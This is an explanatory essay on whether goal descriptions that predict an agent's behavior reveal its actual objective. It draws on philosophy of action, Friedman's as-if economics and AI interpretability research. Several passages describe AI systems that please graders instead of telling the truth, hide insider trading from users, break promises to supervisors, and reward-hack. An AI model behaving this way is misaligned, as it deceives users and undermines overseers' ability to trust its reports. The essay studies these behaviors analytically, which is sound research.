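# Does a Description That Reproduces Behavior Reveal the Underlying Objective?

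## What would it take for a description to reveal an objective?

Goal attribution means explaining or predicting what an agent does by naming a goal it pursues. Economists say that firms seek profit, zoologists say that a fox is hunting for food, and artificial intelligence researchers say that a language model (the kind of program behind a chatbot) prefers truthful answers. Such attributions often predict what the agent will do. Philosophers and economists have argued for decades over how much this success shows. The observer may have found the agent's goal, or only a formula that predicts its behavior.

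An agent's *objective* is what its behavior is organized to bring about, not an observer's summary of that behavior. Behavior has many regular effects that nobody is aiming at. A woman who runs every morning wears out four pairs of shoes a year. "She is trying to wear out shoes" fits her behavior well enough, but that is not why she runs. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), a formal account of intention, distinguishes desired effects from accidental side effects, and counts the means to a desired effect as intended too. A robot that intends to fetch coffee also intends to get the beans, work the espresso machine and stop anyone from switching it off before the coffee arrives, provided it believes that these steps lead to the coffee.

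A *policy* is the rule that gives an agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. This includes situations that never come up, so any record of behavior is only a sample of the policy. A *goal description* is a statement in ordinary language of what an agent supposedly values or pursues. The *predictor* is the person or model who uses the description to predict what the agent will do, and *reproduction accuracy* is the share of the agent's outputs that the predictor gets right. Researchers have developed automated methods to search for descriptions with high reproduction accuracy. This accuracy depends on the predictor and the test cases as well as the description. For example, given the description "tells the truth", a predictor who knows no chemistry will predict the same agent's answers to chemistry questions less accurately than a chemist would.

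### Three claims that sound alike

Suppose a researcher announces that "prefers truthful answers" reproduces 95% of a model's choices. She might mean any of the following:

- The prediction claim: a predictor who applies the description gets the model's outputs right, over some range of cases.
- The causal claim: a preference for truthful answers is what produces those outputs.
- The value claim: the model values truthful answers, and does not just give them as a means to something else or under some kind of compulsion.

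Her 95% is direct evidence for the prediction claim, but the causal claim needs a further argument. A toy case in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) shows why. A system flips two coins, one to decide whether it says it will trade on insider information and the other to decide whether it says it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, the result reads like a planned cover-up. If the coins are weighted toward that result, "covers up its insider trading" predicts what the system prints very well, even though the system doesn't choose concealment because of its effect on the user.

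The classic treatment of this gap in humans is the philosopher Donald Davidson's 1963 essay "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", the first essay in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001). Davidson describes a reason as a favorable attitude toward actions of some kind, paired with a belief that this action is of that kind. The pair "rationalizes" the action if it lets an observer see what the agent saw in it. But Davidson points out that a person can have such a reason and perform the action, and "yet this reason not be the reason why he ...".

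Capraru's *Why are people often rational?* gives an everyday example. Amelie has two reasons to travel to Chicago, because Carol and Steve are both there and she would like to see them both. She goes in order to see Carol. An observer who says she went to see Steve has cited a reason that she really has, and that reason makes the trip sensible and would have predicted it. The explanation is still wrong, because Amelie would have stayed at home if Carol had been away.

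Davidson held that Carol is the reason because the wish to see her caused the trip. Capraru recounts two opposing views. Carl Ginet holds that an accompanying intention picks out the reason, whether or not it causes anything, and George Wilson and Scott Sehon hold that purpose is a basic feature of action, not reducible to causation. Capraru grants that these replies meet Davidson's challenge but still defends the causal view, because people so often do what they have reason to do that the match would be a huge coincidence if reasons had no causal power. This is an argument from successful prediction to causes, so it bears on what follows. Even if it succeeds, it supports only the general thesis that reasons cause actions and doesn't help decide between Carol and Steve. Both camps agree that there is a correct answer to that question and disagree only about what makes it correct.

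Causation alone is also not enough. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's “Actions, Reasons, and Causes”*, stresses that Davidson gave only necessary conditions for acting intentionally, and quotes Davidson's later example of a climber. The climber is holding another man on a rope, wants to be rid of the weight, and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His want caused the act that would satisfy it, but he did not let go for that reason. A common fix is to require that the want also guide the act as it happens. The climber's want triggered the loosening but did not guide it, so it would be odd to describe the movement of his hand as organized around getting rid of the other man.

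The value claim goes further. Davidson imagines a man who has had a yen all his life to drink a can of paint but never thinks it worth doing, even when he gives in. The yen explains why he drinks the paint but would be a poor guide to what he values. In a milder case, James goes to church to please his mother. Someone who knows this knows his intention in going, but still can't tell whether he enjoys pleasing her or thinks it his duty. The difference could matter a good deal for predicting what he does after a quarrel.

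With language models, it is also unclear whose objective the behavior reflects. Shkolnikov compares a model that follows its prompt to a person who reads out a misleading script. The listener is deceived, but the strategy came from the script. Yet an objective in the prompt does not always explain what the model does. In one of Shkolnikov's experiments, two models played a trading system called Alpha, whose stated objective was to maximize quarterly returns, and had to report on a trade based on an inside tip. If the models had followed that objective, the role should have made them more inclined to hide the tip when hiding it saved the gains, and less inclined when hiding it forfeited them. Under positively worded questions, the role raised the preference for hiding in both cases. The increases were 12 and 9 percentage points in the two models when hiding saved the gains, and 3 and 4 points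 when it forfeited them. The comparison was exploratory, and checks on whether the models had registered the payoffs fell below standard, so it is only weak evidence that "Alpha wants profit" predicted the direction of the behavior when hiding saved the gains without identifying what drove it.

### The assistant and its graders

Consider an assistant that answers yes-or-no questions. Human graders mark its answers, and on a test of 1,000 questions the graders are right about 990. On the other ten they accept the false answer and reject the true one. The assistant always gives the answer that its graders would mark correct. A predictor who knows both the true answers and the graders' verdicts tries out two goal descriptions:

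| Goal description | All 1,000 questions | The 990 questions without grader errors |
|---|---|---|
| "Tell the truth" | 99% | 100% |
| "Say what graders accept" | 100% | 100% |

The test's only evidence about which description is better is the 1% of questions that "tell the truth" fails to predict, though most people would be happy with a score of 99%. Throwing out the ten questions with faulty marks, which is ordinary good practice, raises the score of "tell the truth" to 100% and removes the only evidence against it. Sampling can also remove that evidence by accident. A tester who draws 50 of the 1,000 questions at random will miss all ten errors about 60% of the time.

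The example simplifies a problem in training AI systems described in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). In that problem, a system guards a diamond in a vault, and a second component, the "reporter", answers questions about what is happening there. People train the reporter on cases they can judge for themselves. One reporter that would do well is the "direct translator", which puts into words what the system has worked out about the vault. Another is the "human simulator", which works out what a person watching video of the vault would believe and gives that answer. If people ever mislabel a case, the human simulator fits the labels better because it copies the mistake. If they never do, the two give the same answers throughout training, so nothing in the data favors either. The training process then has the same difficulty as the outside observer with the cleaned-up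 test.

There are also more than two candidates. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), an essay on that report, suggests that a model rewarded for true answers to everyday questions might instead have learned to give whatever answer would get the most votes on the question-and-answer site Quora.

The difference between the two descriptions would matter little if the assistant only met questions like those on the test, but it matters when graders can be fooled. Suppose the assistant is asked whether a long computer program is free of security flaws, and the program contains one that the graders would never spot. "Tell the truth" predicts that the assistant will answer no, while "say what graders accept" correctly predicts that it will answer yes. If graders are wrong about 40% of such questions, "tell the truth" will reproduce only 60% of the assistant's answers to them, and no one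 could have predicted this from the original 99%. The hard cases also need not turn up at random. The vault system of Christiano and colleagues searches for plans whose results look good to people, and a plan that tampers with the camera looks very good. A direct translator would report the tampering, but a human simulator would report that the diamond is safe, so the search would keep favoring deceptive plans.

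OpenAI found that its o3 and newer models reasoned more about rewards, grading and oversight over the course of some reinforcement learning. This stage of training scores a model's outputs and makes high-scoring behavior more likely.

### Which rivals a test could separate

The ten grader errors favor "say what graders accept", but not conclusively. The assistant might be trying to tell the truth and make the same ten mistakes because it learned its facts from the same faulty textbooks as the graders. An observer who knows neither an agent's goals nor its beliefs can explain the same behavior with different combinations of the two. For language models both are usually in doubt, which is why *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) calls such attributions "very underdetermined".

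Still, a feasible test could tell the sincere assistant from the grader-pleaser. The test would change what the assistant believes about its graders but not what it believes about the subject matter. Only the grader-pleaser should then change its answers.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, ran a test of this kind on intermediate versions of o3, from a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of the same version on thousands of invented documents, using a different set for each copy. In one set, the automated grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, these preferences are reversed. Both copies then had to choose, in a coding task, between finishing the job and keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor. A version from late in the run broke the promise 87%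 of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. On the ordinary training tasks, where the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that serves the grader would have looked the same as one that serves the developers.

The two sets of preferences had to conflict. In preliminary trials, the documents described only one authority, and the models drew inferences that spoiled the test. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned that European law favors a certain style of code, inferred that the leadership must endorse European law, and adopted the style. Even a feasible test may therefore need careful design to distinguish between rival hypotheses.

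Even the careful version does not rule out every rival explanation. A model might want its graders' approval for its own sake, or because approval protects it from modification. Højmark and colleagues do not try to distinguish these motives, since both models follow the grader as long as oversight is present. Behavior could in principle distinguish them, but only if graders had lost all power over anything the model cared about, and that situation is hard to stage convincingly.

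For other pairs, no situation would reveal a difference. Suppose that every question gets one answer and every answer is either accepted or rejected. An assistant that tries to have as many answers accepted as possible will then always behave the same way as one that tries to have as few rejected as possible. These may be one objective in two wordings, and formal results on how many objectives fit the same behavior concern less trivial families. A second pair differs more clearly. One assistant works out, for each question, what its graders would accept. Another looks up its answer in a stored table that happens to list the accepted answer for every possible question in every possible situation. The two have the same policy, so no examination of their answers could tell them apart. "Say what graders accept" predicts both perfectly, but only in the first assistant does anything correspond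 to working out what the graders want.

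## How are goal descriptions recovered from behavior, and how well do they work?

The example of the question-answering assistant started with two goal descriptions to compare. With a real agent, someone first has to think of the descriptions, and a person reading thousands of outputs will miss many candidates. Researchers now use a language model to propose descriptions from samples of behavior, then test them and keep those that best reproduce the behavior.

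Much of this work starts from *pairwise preferences*, where a person or a model sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. AI companies collect many of these choices and use them to train a *reward model*, a program that estimates how much people would like each response. Those estimates serve as the scores in reinforcement learning. The choices usually come without reasons, so developers often don't know what they are rewarding.

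### Compressing choices into principles

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, gave the first clear statement of the method. In ordinary Constitutional AI, a language model judges responses by a written list of principles, the "constitution". Findeis and colleagues start from the judgments and look for the list. For a language model *M* and a limit of *n* principles, the problem is to choose the constitution *c* that solves:

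> maximize agreement(original preferences, preferences of *M* given *c*), where *c* has at most *n* principles

Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two sets of preferences match. It is therefore a reproduction accuracy, with *M* as the predictor. The limit on *n* matters because an unlimited constitution could simply list every choice in the data. The algorithm has five steps:

1. *Generation.* A language model sees one pair at a time, along with the choice, and proposes rules that might explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
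2. *Clustering.* The algorithm groups rules that mean nearly the same thing.
3. *Subsampling.* It keeps one rule from each group, picked at random.
4. *Testing.* A language model applies each remaining rule to each pair and votes for the first response, the second, or "not relevant".
5. *Filtering.* The algorithm drops rules that hurt agreement or apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top *n*.

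A reason that no model proposes in step 1 can't appear in the constitution, however well it would have scored.

Findeis and colleagues first tried the algorithm on three synthetic datasets of 30 pairs, each built from three known rules. In the first, the rules were to prefer cats to dogs, green to blue, and lemon ice cream to raspberry, choices on which a language model should have no strong leaning. In the second, they were to prefer truthful, helpful and polite answers, and the third reversed the second's labels. The researchers then turned to AlpacaEval, a collection of 648 pairs, each judged by four people. In each run they used 65 pairs to find the principles and another 65 to test them, once with the majority's labels and once with those labels reversed. The table gives average agreement over six runs.

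| Data | Predictor | Without principles | With principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats, green, lemon | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 38% | 87% |
| Truthful, helpful, polite | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 100% | 92% |
| The same, reversed | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0% | 84% |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4o | 73% | 68% |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 65% | 67% |
| AlpacaEval, reversed | GPT-4o | 27% | 66% |
| AlpacaEval, reversed | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 36% | 39% |

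The scores on the synthetic data are somewhat inflated because the algorithm was scored on the same 30 pairs it used to find its principles. Still, the recovered principles often closely matched the rules behind the labels, so the method can find the right description when a few simple rules produced the behavior.

### What the predictor contributes

GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 92% on the truthful, helpful and polite answers with a constitution and 100% without one. It already preferred such answers, so it didn't need the principles. A researcher who reported only the 92% would seem to have strong evidence for her description, even though the model scored higher without it.

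The researcher whose description "prefers truthful answers" reproduces 95% of a model's choices therefore also needs the same predictor's score without the description. If that score is 94%, her description has added one percentage point. Normalized simulatability gain, a measure for testing explanations, includes a baseline of this kind in its score. A description can still be true when the gain is small, as in the synthetic set, where the labels did come from a rule favoring truthful answers. But the high score isn't evidence for the description, because the predictor would have scored almost as well without it, so Findeis and colleagues consider their test most informative for preferences that the predictor doesn't follow by default.

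The reversed AlpacaEval labels are such a case, and accuracy there varied widely with the model making the predictions. Given the principles, GPT-4o rose from 27% to 66%, but GPT-3.5-Turbo reached only 39%, which is worse than chance. When Findeis and colleagues tested the constitution that had done best in training with different models, GPT-4o scored 70% on the test pairs and two Claude 3 models scored 59% and 60%. A description's accuracy therefore depends on the model applying it.

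Even GPT-4o's score of 66% is due in good part to the model itself. Reversing every answer it gave without principles would have scored 72%. Findeis and colleagues suspect that a few contrary principles can bring out an "opposite persona", so that the model reverses its usual judgment even on pairs the principles don't cover. If so, much of the gain comes from reversing the model's own preferences, and the specific content of the principles matters less than it seems.

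The researchers made the reversed labels by swapping the choices of people who had picked the responses they thought better, so nobody involved preferred the worse responses. A constitution that predicts these labels is a *predictive surrogate*, a goal description that predicts behavior in some range of cases without naming what produces it.

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the original paper, measured how much the predictor adds. A list of principles leaves open what to do when two of them conflict or none quite fits, so the paper compared two ways of applying the same list. In one, a language model reads the principles and uses its own discretion to judge each pair. In the other, each principle counts as one vote and the majority decides. Across three datasets and six models, the two methods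 gave the same answer on only 73% of pairs. The language model reproduced 64.5% of the original choices and the majority vote 60.7%. Since each pair has only two possible answers, these figures imply that the two methods were both right on only about 49% of pairs.

The disagreement starts before the principles are combined. When two models both found a principle relevant to a pair, they agreed 72% of the time on which response it favored. A single model asked twice gave the same answer 81% of the time, so noise explains only part of the disagreement.

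On AlpacaEval, DeepSeek v3.1 reproduced 68% of the choices using a constitution of 30 principles, even though at least half of these applied to none of the 128 test pairs. This was the best score of the six models on that dataset, and a majority vote over the same principles reached only 62%. Clifford and colleagues conclude that some of the accuracy comes from the judge's "implicit policy". Bad principles cause part of the problem, and the researchers reduced it by discarding weak principles early and rewriting borderline ones. With the improved lists, the majority vote came within a point of the language model (64.6% against 65.5%), and agreement between the two rose to 78%. Different models still interpreted the same principle differently about as often as before.

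Another remedy is to use a predictor with no built-in preferences about responses. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network to find 32 ways in which the paired responses in a dataset differ, of which about four apply to any one pair. A language model describes each difference in words, such as "uses emojis". A standard statistical formula then estimates how each difference affects the chance that a response wins, holding length fixed. Anyone can inspect these estimates. For example, in data from LMArena, a public site that ranks chatbots, responses that refuse the user's request win 31 percentage points less often.

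The formula is more transparent than an ordinary reward model but less accurate. It averaged 0.67 over seven datasets, compared with 0.77 for the reward model, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The formula uses the network's numbers, not the written descriptions, so its accuracy doesn't necessarily carry over to the descriptions. Movva and colleagues check the wording separately by asking a language model to apply each description, then dropping those whose results don't correlate with the numbers. A description that passes this check can still be a loose paraphrase.

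### Equal scores for different reasons

Findeis and colleagues warn that a description may not be the reason for the choices even if it beats the baseline and several predictors apply it in the same way. Very different constitutions can fit a dataset equally well, which they compare to the "Rashomon effect", the statistician Leo Breiman's name for the same problem in statistical models. They also state that they have not shown causation. Their software displays a warning about misreading the results each time it generates a constitution.

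Clifford and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and controversial topics. DeepSeek v3.1 wrote a constitution that reproduced 65.7% of the test choices, and GPT-4o-mini wrote one that reproduced 66.0%. The first constitution favors responses that show understanding of the user's concern, attend to relationships and stay in character. The second favors responses that invite the user to say more, suggest regular maintenance and give cash-flow advice. Clifford and colleagues picked this pair because the scores were close, so it doesn't show how common such ties are. Each model judged the test pairs using its own constitution. If both models chose mostly by their own preferences, even two irrelevant constitutions would have scored about the same.

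Findeis and colleagues found that in three of six runs on the original AlpacaEval labels, the constitution included a principle favoring verbose or redundant responses. They doubt that the annotators consciously followed such a rule. An annotator who wants a complete answer will often pick the longer one, so "prefers long answers" predicts her choices even though length isn't her reason.

Other figures in the same paper support this reading. Findeis and colleagues tested individual principles on about 13,000 pairs from three datasets. Selecting the response that is "overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched people's choices 57% of the time on Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena) and 58% on PRISM. Selecting the one that "contains redundant information" matched only 40% and 35%, where it applied. People seem to have tended to choose longer answers but reject padding, as one would expect if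 they cared about content. This evidence is only suggestive, because GPT-4o-mini decided which answers were redundant.

The verbosity principle is still useful to know, because a reward model trained on these choices could learn to reward length itself, whatever the annotators had in mind. A predictive surrogate may be all a developer needs to clean up training data, but it would mislead someone who wants to know what the annotators value.

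Movva and colleagues also checked their method against annotators' written explanations of their choices, which were available in one dataset. They used a language model to compare 5,000 explanations with the differences the method had found in the same pair, and 60% matched at least one. Only 33% matched when they substituted differences that did not apply to the pair. This agreement is better evidence than accuracy alone, but people often misreport their reasons, and Movva and colleagues do not claim that the differences cause the choices.

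They also point out that a dataset can reveal a preference only about something that varies within its pairs, and no analysis of existing choices can overcome this limit. If both responses are always truthful, the choices can't show whether the annotator cares about truth. The test of the question-answering assistant had the same limit once the ten grader errors were gone.

### Breaking a reward into parts

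A developer who has already trained a model on some reward may want to know what that reward encouraged. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, present a system for this called Obj-Disco. It needs the reward scores and several copies of the language model saved in the course of training, known as checkpoints. Chen and colleagues call the parts that it finds "objectives", but each one is a goal description with a scoring method attached. A language model reads a description such as "increase response length and verbosity" and rates how well a response fits it. The aim is to approximate the reward for a response *y* to a prompt *x* by a weighted sum of *k* such ratings:

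> reward(*x*, *y*) ≈ *w*₁*r*₁(*x*, *y*) + … + *w*ₖ*r*ₖ(*x*, *y*)

Obj-Disco builds the list one description at a time. In each round, it draws 100 prompts and selects the 25 for which the current list predicts the reward worst. A language model compares the responses to these prompts from checkpoint to checkpoint and proposes new descriptions of what changed. The system selects the proposal that most reduces the remaining error and puts it through two checks. Other language models, given the description, must rate responses in roughly the same way, and the average rating must follow a regular curve over training, such as a steady rise or a rise that levels off. A description that passes both checks joins the list.

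To test a finished list, Chen and colleagues train a new model on the weighted sum in place of the real reward. They then score its responses with the real reward and divide its average score by that of a model trained on the real reward, a ratio they call Model-Fit. Obj-Disco's Model-Fit consistently exceeded 90%, both when the real reward was a known mix of three descriptions (for summaries, thoroughness, clarity and suitability for a general audience) and when it came from publicly available reward models. Two simpler methods did not consistently exceed 90%.

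The 90% Model-Fit is less impressive than it sounds, because the ratio does not subtract the reward the model could get before training. If an untrained model averages 0.72 and a fully trained one averages 0.80, the untrained model would have a Model-Fit of 90% without any list. This is the same missing-baseline problem as with constitutions. Two models can also get the same average reward while giving quite different responses.

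Chen and colleagues go further than Findeis and colleagues by saying that their descriptions are causal. They base this on a study in which 16 people made 480 comparisons. In each comparison, a participant saw a response from the original trained model and picked the most similar of four others. Three came from models trained on the lists that Obj-Disco and the two simpler methods had found, and the fourth came from the model before this training. Participants picked the Obj-Disco model's response 35.6% of the time, those of the models trained on the simpler methods' lists 27.1% and 16.7%, and that of the model before this training 20.6%. With random guessing, each would be picked 25% of the time.

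Because retraining is an intervention, it provides stronger evidence than a correlation. It shows that rewarding these descriptions is enough to make a new model behave somewhat like the original, but not that the original reward depended on the qualities described. For example, if the original reward model simply gave longer responses higher scores, a new model trained to be "thorough" would also write long responses, and participants would find it similar to the original.

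A second gap lies between the reward and the model trained on it. In the vault problem of Christiano and colleagues, the same labels could produce either of the two reporters. Likewise, even a perfect description of a reward would not establish the trained model's objective.

Obj-Disco can still be useful. In a case study, Chen and colleagues trained a model with a reward for helpfulness on prompts that people had written to provoke harmful responses. In 59% of 34 runs, Obj-Disco found at least one description that a language model classed as misaligned, such as "increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts". A method that generated all the descriptions at once never found one. A version of Obj-Disco that chose from 15 descriptions prepared in advance found one in 44% of runs, and the difference between 44% and 59% could easily be chance.

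In one run, the researchers replaced a harmful description with a corrective one, "reduce facilitation of illegal or harmful advice", and retrained the model. In ten further runs, they found nothing misaligned. If the problem had persisted at the old rate, the chance of ten clean runs would have been roughly 1 in 7,000. A developer could rely on that result without determining the first model's objective.

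The lists varied considerably from run to run. One included the description about permissiveness, with a weight of 0.08, and another included "reduce explicit endorsement of illegal or harmful activities", with a weight of 0.03. These could both be true, since a model might discuss crimes more freely while endorsing them less, but a developer who ran the system only once would have formed a very different impression depending on which list it produced. Chen and colleagues attribute the variation to randomness in the model that proposes descriptions. People also found the descriptions hard to apply. When shown examples that Obj-Disco had selected as typical, participants picked the right description from four options 40% of the time.

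### Newer methods

A reward model that favors length and one that favors thoroughness will score responses differently if one quality changes and the other stays fixed. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses this kind of edit after identifying six features that reward models may wrongly favor, including redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. For each pair of responses, GPT-4o was asked to add one of these features to the less preferred response without changing its meaning or quality, while the preferred response stayed the same. Three reward models were then trained further on the edited pairs to stop favoring the features. All three improved on two benchmarks for such biases, and their general performance largely held up. This suggests that they had been rewarding the features before, provided that GPT-4o's edits left quality unchanged.

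Other recent work uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behavior. *IR³* (2026) studies the trained language model rather than its training data. It reconstructs a separate reward network that would explain the model's behavior, then breaks that network into interpretable features to look for signs of reward hacking, or earning high reward in ways the developers did not intend. The method starts from behavior, unlike methods that try to reconstruct a model's internal activity from a description.

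*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) objects that earlier methods of this kind give a single, overconfident answer when many reward functions fit the behavior. Its method instead infers a probability distribution over reward functions, which narrows as evidence accumulates. It also flags prompts that differ too much from the earlier evidence for the inferred reward to be trusted. Training a model on the inferred reward reduced toxic output about as much as training on the real one. As with Model-Fit, this shows that the inferred reward is a good substitute in training, but a reward function could be a good substitute without matching the original.

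## Does successful prediction make the truth of the assumed motive irrelevant?

A developer with a good substitute for a reward function may not care whether it matches the original. Economists had a similar argument in the 1940s about their assumption that firms maximize profits. In its exact form, the assumption meant that a firm expands production until the cost of one more unit (marginal cost) equals the revenue from selling it (marginal revenue). Critics asked businessmen how they set prices, and many described a simpler method, such as adding a margin to their average cost. The critics took this as evidence against the theory.

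The economist Milton Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, defended the theory without claiming that businessmen do these calculations. He argued roughly as follows:

1. A science aims at correct predictions about things that nobody has yet observed. These can include past events, such as something that happened in 1906 and that a search of the records could confirm.
2. The test of a hypothesis is whether its predictions hold for the phenomena it is supposed to cover, and whether they hold more often than those of its rivals.
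3. A useful hypothesis explains much by little, so its assumptions always leave things out and are never fully accurate. What matters is whether they are close enough for the purpose.
4. The only way to find out whether they are close enough is to see whether the predictions are good enough.
5. Comparing the assumptions with reality is therefore not a separate test.

If Friedman is right, a survey showing that businessmen don't try to maximize profits is no evidence against a theory of prices that assumes they do. The theory needs only an *as-if hypothesis*, the claim that an agent behaves as it would if it had a certain goal, whether or not it has that goal. Friedman's standard is narrower than the one the philosopher Bas van Fraassen later proposed, which requires a theory to be right about everything observable.

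### The ball, the leaves, the billiard player and the firm

Friedman's first example is the formula for a falling body:

> *s* = ½*gt*²

Here *s* is the distance in feet, *t* is the time in seconds, and *g* is about 32 feet per second per second. The formula predicts that a compact ball dropped from a 64-foot roof will land after two seconds, which is very nearly right. Yet the formula describes a fall in a vacuum, and air at sea level presses with about 15 pounds per square inch. Friedman thinks it foolish to ask in the abstract whether 15 is close enough to zero. It is close enough for the ball because the formula predicts the ball's fall well, but not for a feather, where the formula fails.

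The formula also fails for a ball dropped from an airplane at 30,000 feet. It predicts that the ball will fall the first 10,000 feet in 25 seconds and reach 800 feet per second, but a real ball stops gaining speed well before it hits the ground. Although the air is thinner at that height than on the roof, which makes the assumption of a vacuum more accurate, the prediction is worse. Air pressure alone is therefore not enough to determine where the formula is reliable.

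Friedman concludes that a statement of where a hypothesis works, and with how much error, is part of the hypothesis. It is also the part scientists are most likely to revise as they learn more. By this standard, "prefers truthful answers" is an incomplete hypothesis without a statement of which questions it covers. "Tell the truth" predicted the question-answering assistant's answers far less accurately on programs with hidden flaws than on the original test.

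Friedman's next example comes closer to motives. Suppose that leaves grow where they would if each one deliberately sought as much sunlight as possible, knew the relevant physics and could jump to any free spot. This hypothesis correctly implies that leaves are generally denser on the south side of a tree, but less so on the northern slope of a hill. Leaves do not deliberate or jump, but Friedman doesn't count this against the hypothesis, which concerns only where the leaves are. He still prefers the usual explanation, that leaves grow and survive better in sunlight, because it belongs to a more general theory that has passed more tests, not because its assumptions are more realistic.

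He also explains why the fiction is useful. A list of rules could replace it, stating where the leaves are on a tree in a level field, on a tree on a shaded slope, and so on. "Leaves seek sunlight" summarizes the whole list and indicates which features of the surroundings matter. A goal description can do the same for a policy.

An expert billiard player makes shots as if he knew the formulas for the paths of the balls and could solve them instantly. If someone asks how he does it, he may say that he "just figures it out" and rub a rabbit's foot for luck. Firms likewise behave as if they sought the highest expected returns and knew all they needed to about costs and demand.

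These cases differ in how much is fictional. The billiard player really is trying to sink the ball, so only the calculations are fictional, whereas the leaves aren't trying to do anything. A firm's owner might be trying to maximize profit by rough methods, or might want a quiet life and have stumbled on profitable habits. An as-if hypothesis could predict equally well in all these cases, so its success can't show which one applies.

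### Why the fit might not depend on the motive

Friedman explains the success of the profit hypothesis partly by natural selection. A firm may choose its actions by habit, by chance or some other way. If those actions happen to match what a well-informed profit maximizer would do, the firm prospers and can expand. If not, it loses resources and survives only with outside money. Most surviving firms will therefore behave like profit maximizers, whatever their owners want.

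The selection argument supports the prediction but weakens any inference to the motive. If selection would make firms' behavior fit the prediction whatever their owners wanted, the fit is little evidence that the owners want maximum profit. In *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, Mäki recalls the economist Tjalling Koopmans's 1957 reply that economists who rely on selection should develop an account of how it works. Such an account would also help show when firms' behavior stops fitting the prediction. A firm with a legal monopoly, for instance, might survive for decades without maximizing anything.

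Training a language model is also a kind of selection, since it strengthens whatever led to high scores. We would therefore expect trained models with many different motives to behave as if they wanted what their graders reward. The two possible reporters in the vault problem were an example.

Friedman relies even more on the profit hypothesis's record of being used without being contradicted, although he admits that this record is hard to document. The philosopher Alexander Rosenberg denies that the record was good. In his view, as Picchio reports in *When the "Realism of Assumptions" Mattered*, critics attacked the assumptions because they were already dissatisfied with the predictions.

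Even a hypothesis with a good record of prediction would still have rivals. Friedman himself says that if one hypothesis fits the evidence, infinitely many do. Suppose a new tax raises the price of a good by exactly the amount of the tax. Competition could produce this result, and so could a monopoly facing the right pattern of demand. Friedman recommends choosing between hypotheses by simplicity and fruitfulness, and admits that the choice is partly arbitrary. Choosing this way does little harm if the aim is to predict prices, but it is a poor way to find out what somebody wants.

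### Predicting prices and proving a conspiracy

Two less famous passages in the essay bear on motives. The first concerns basing-point pricing, in which every seller quotes a delivered price that includes freight from an agreed location, even if the goods come from somewhere else. Each buyer then gets the same quote from every seller. Friedman starts from the hypothesis that firms seek the highest returns by any means, including monopoly power. It implies that firms will tend to adopt this system when there are few producers, transport is expensive, demand is geographically unstable and the law forbids open price agreements. If they do, the hypothesis has correctly predicted market behavior.

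A prosecutor, by contrast, wants to know which firms to charge with conspiracy, so she needs to know whether firms that use the system generally leave other evidence of collusion, such as letters and memorandums. Friedman writes that a hypothesis that predicts prices well need not predict this evidence. Success with prices gives some confidence that it will, but how much depends on how closely related the two kinds of phenomena are, which is a matter of judgment.

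Even on Friedman's view, then, a hypothesis can predict prices correctly and still be wrong about the evidence of intent. A researcher who wants to know whether an assistant is trying to please its graders is in the prosecutor's position, even if her description predicts the assistant's answers. She may learn little from those answers about what she would find in its written reasoning.

In the second passage, Friedman compares testing an economic theory by asking businessmen about their decisions to testing theories of longevity by asking octogenarians why they have lived so long. A woman of 85 may credit a daily glass of sherry, but her age gives her no special authority on the cause. Friedman objects only to using questionnaires as tests, and he allows in a footnote that they may be "extremely valuable in suggesting leads to follow" when a prediction has failed.

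The comparison is a little unfair to the businessmen, because a businessman chose his prices and may remember something about how, whereas people don't choose to reach 85. Friedman's prosecutor also relies on businessmen's words. The main difference between the letters she looks for and questionnaire answers is that people wrote the letters while running the scheme, not afterwards for a researcher.

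### What kind of falsehood is it?

In 1963 the American Economic Association published comments by the economist Paul Samuelson and the philosopher Ernest Nagel on Friedman's essay. Samuelson called Friedman's position the "F-twist" and described it as the view that a theory is vindicated if some of its consequences hold to a useful approximation, and that the realism of its assumptions is "quite irrelevant to its validity and worth" (quoted in Hoover 2004, *Milton Friedman's Stance*). He objected that a theory implies its own assumptions, so a false assumption is a false consequence. If only some of the consequences hold, the evidence supports those and not the rest of the theory.

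Friedman has a partial answer, because he never required a hypothesis to work outside its intended range. He could also keep "leaves seek sunlight" as shorthand for the successful predictions without claiming anything about what leaves seek. But this second reply concedes Samuelson's point, because the motive then only restates the predictions, and their success is not evidence for it.

Nagel pointed out that "unrealistic" has several senses. A theory can be unrealistic because it is incomplete or because it is false, and Mäki accuses Friedman of confusing the two. Friedman ridicules the demand for realism by imagining a theory of the wheat market that lists every trader's eye color and the chemistry of the soil. Every theory leaves out details like these, but leaving out a trader's eye color is different from claiming that he wants to maximize profit when he doesn't.

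Musgrave (1981), in *'Unreal Assumptions' in Economic Theory*, traces the F-twist to a failure to distinguish three types of assumption. The falling ball can illustrate all of them:

- A negligibility assumption states that some factor has a negligible effect: "Air resistance makes no noticeable difference to this ball."
- A domain assumption states where the theory applies: "Use the formula only where air resistance makes no noticeable difference."
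- A heuristic assumption simplifies the development of the theory: "Suppose for now that there is no air, and add it later."

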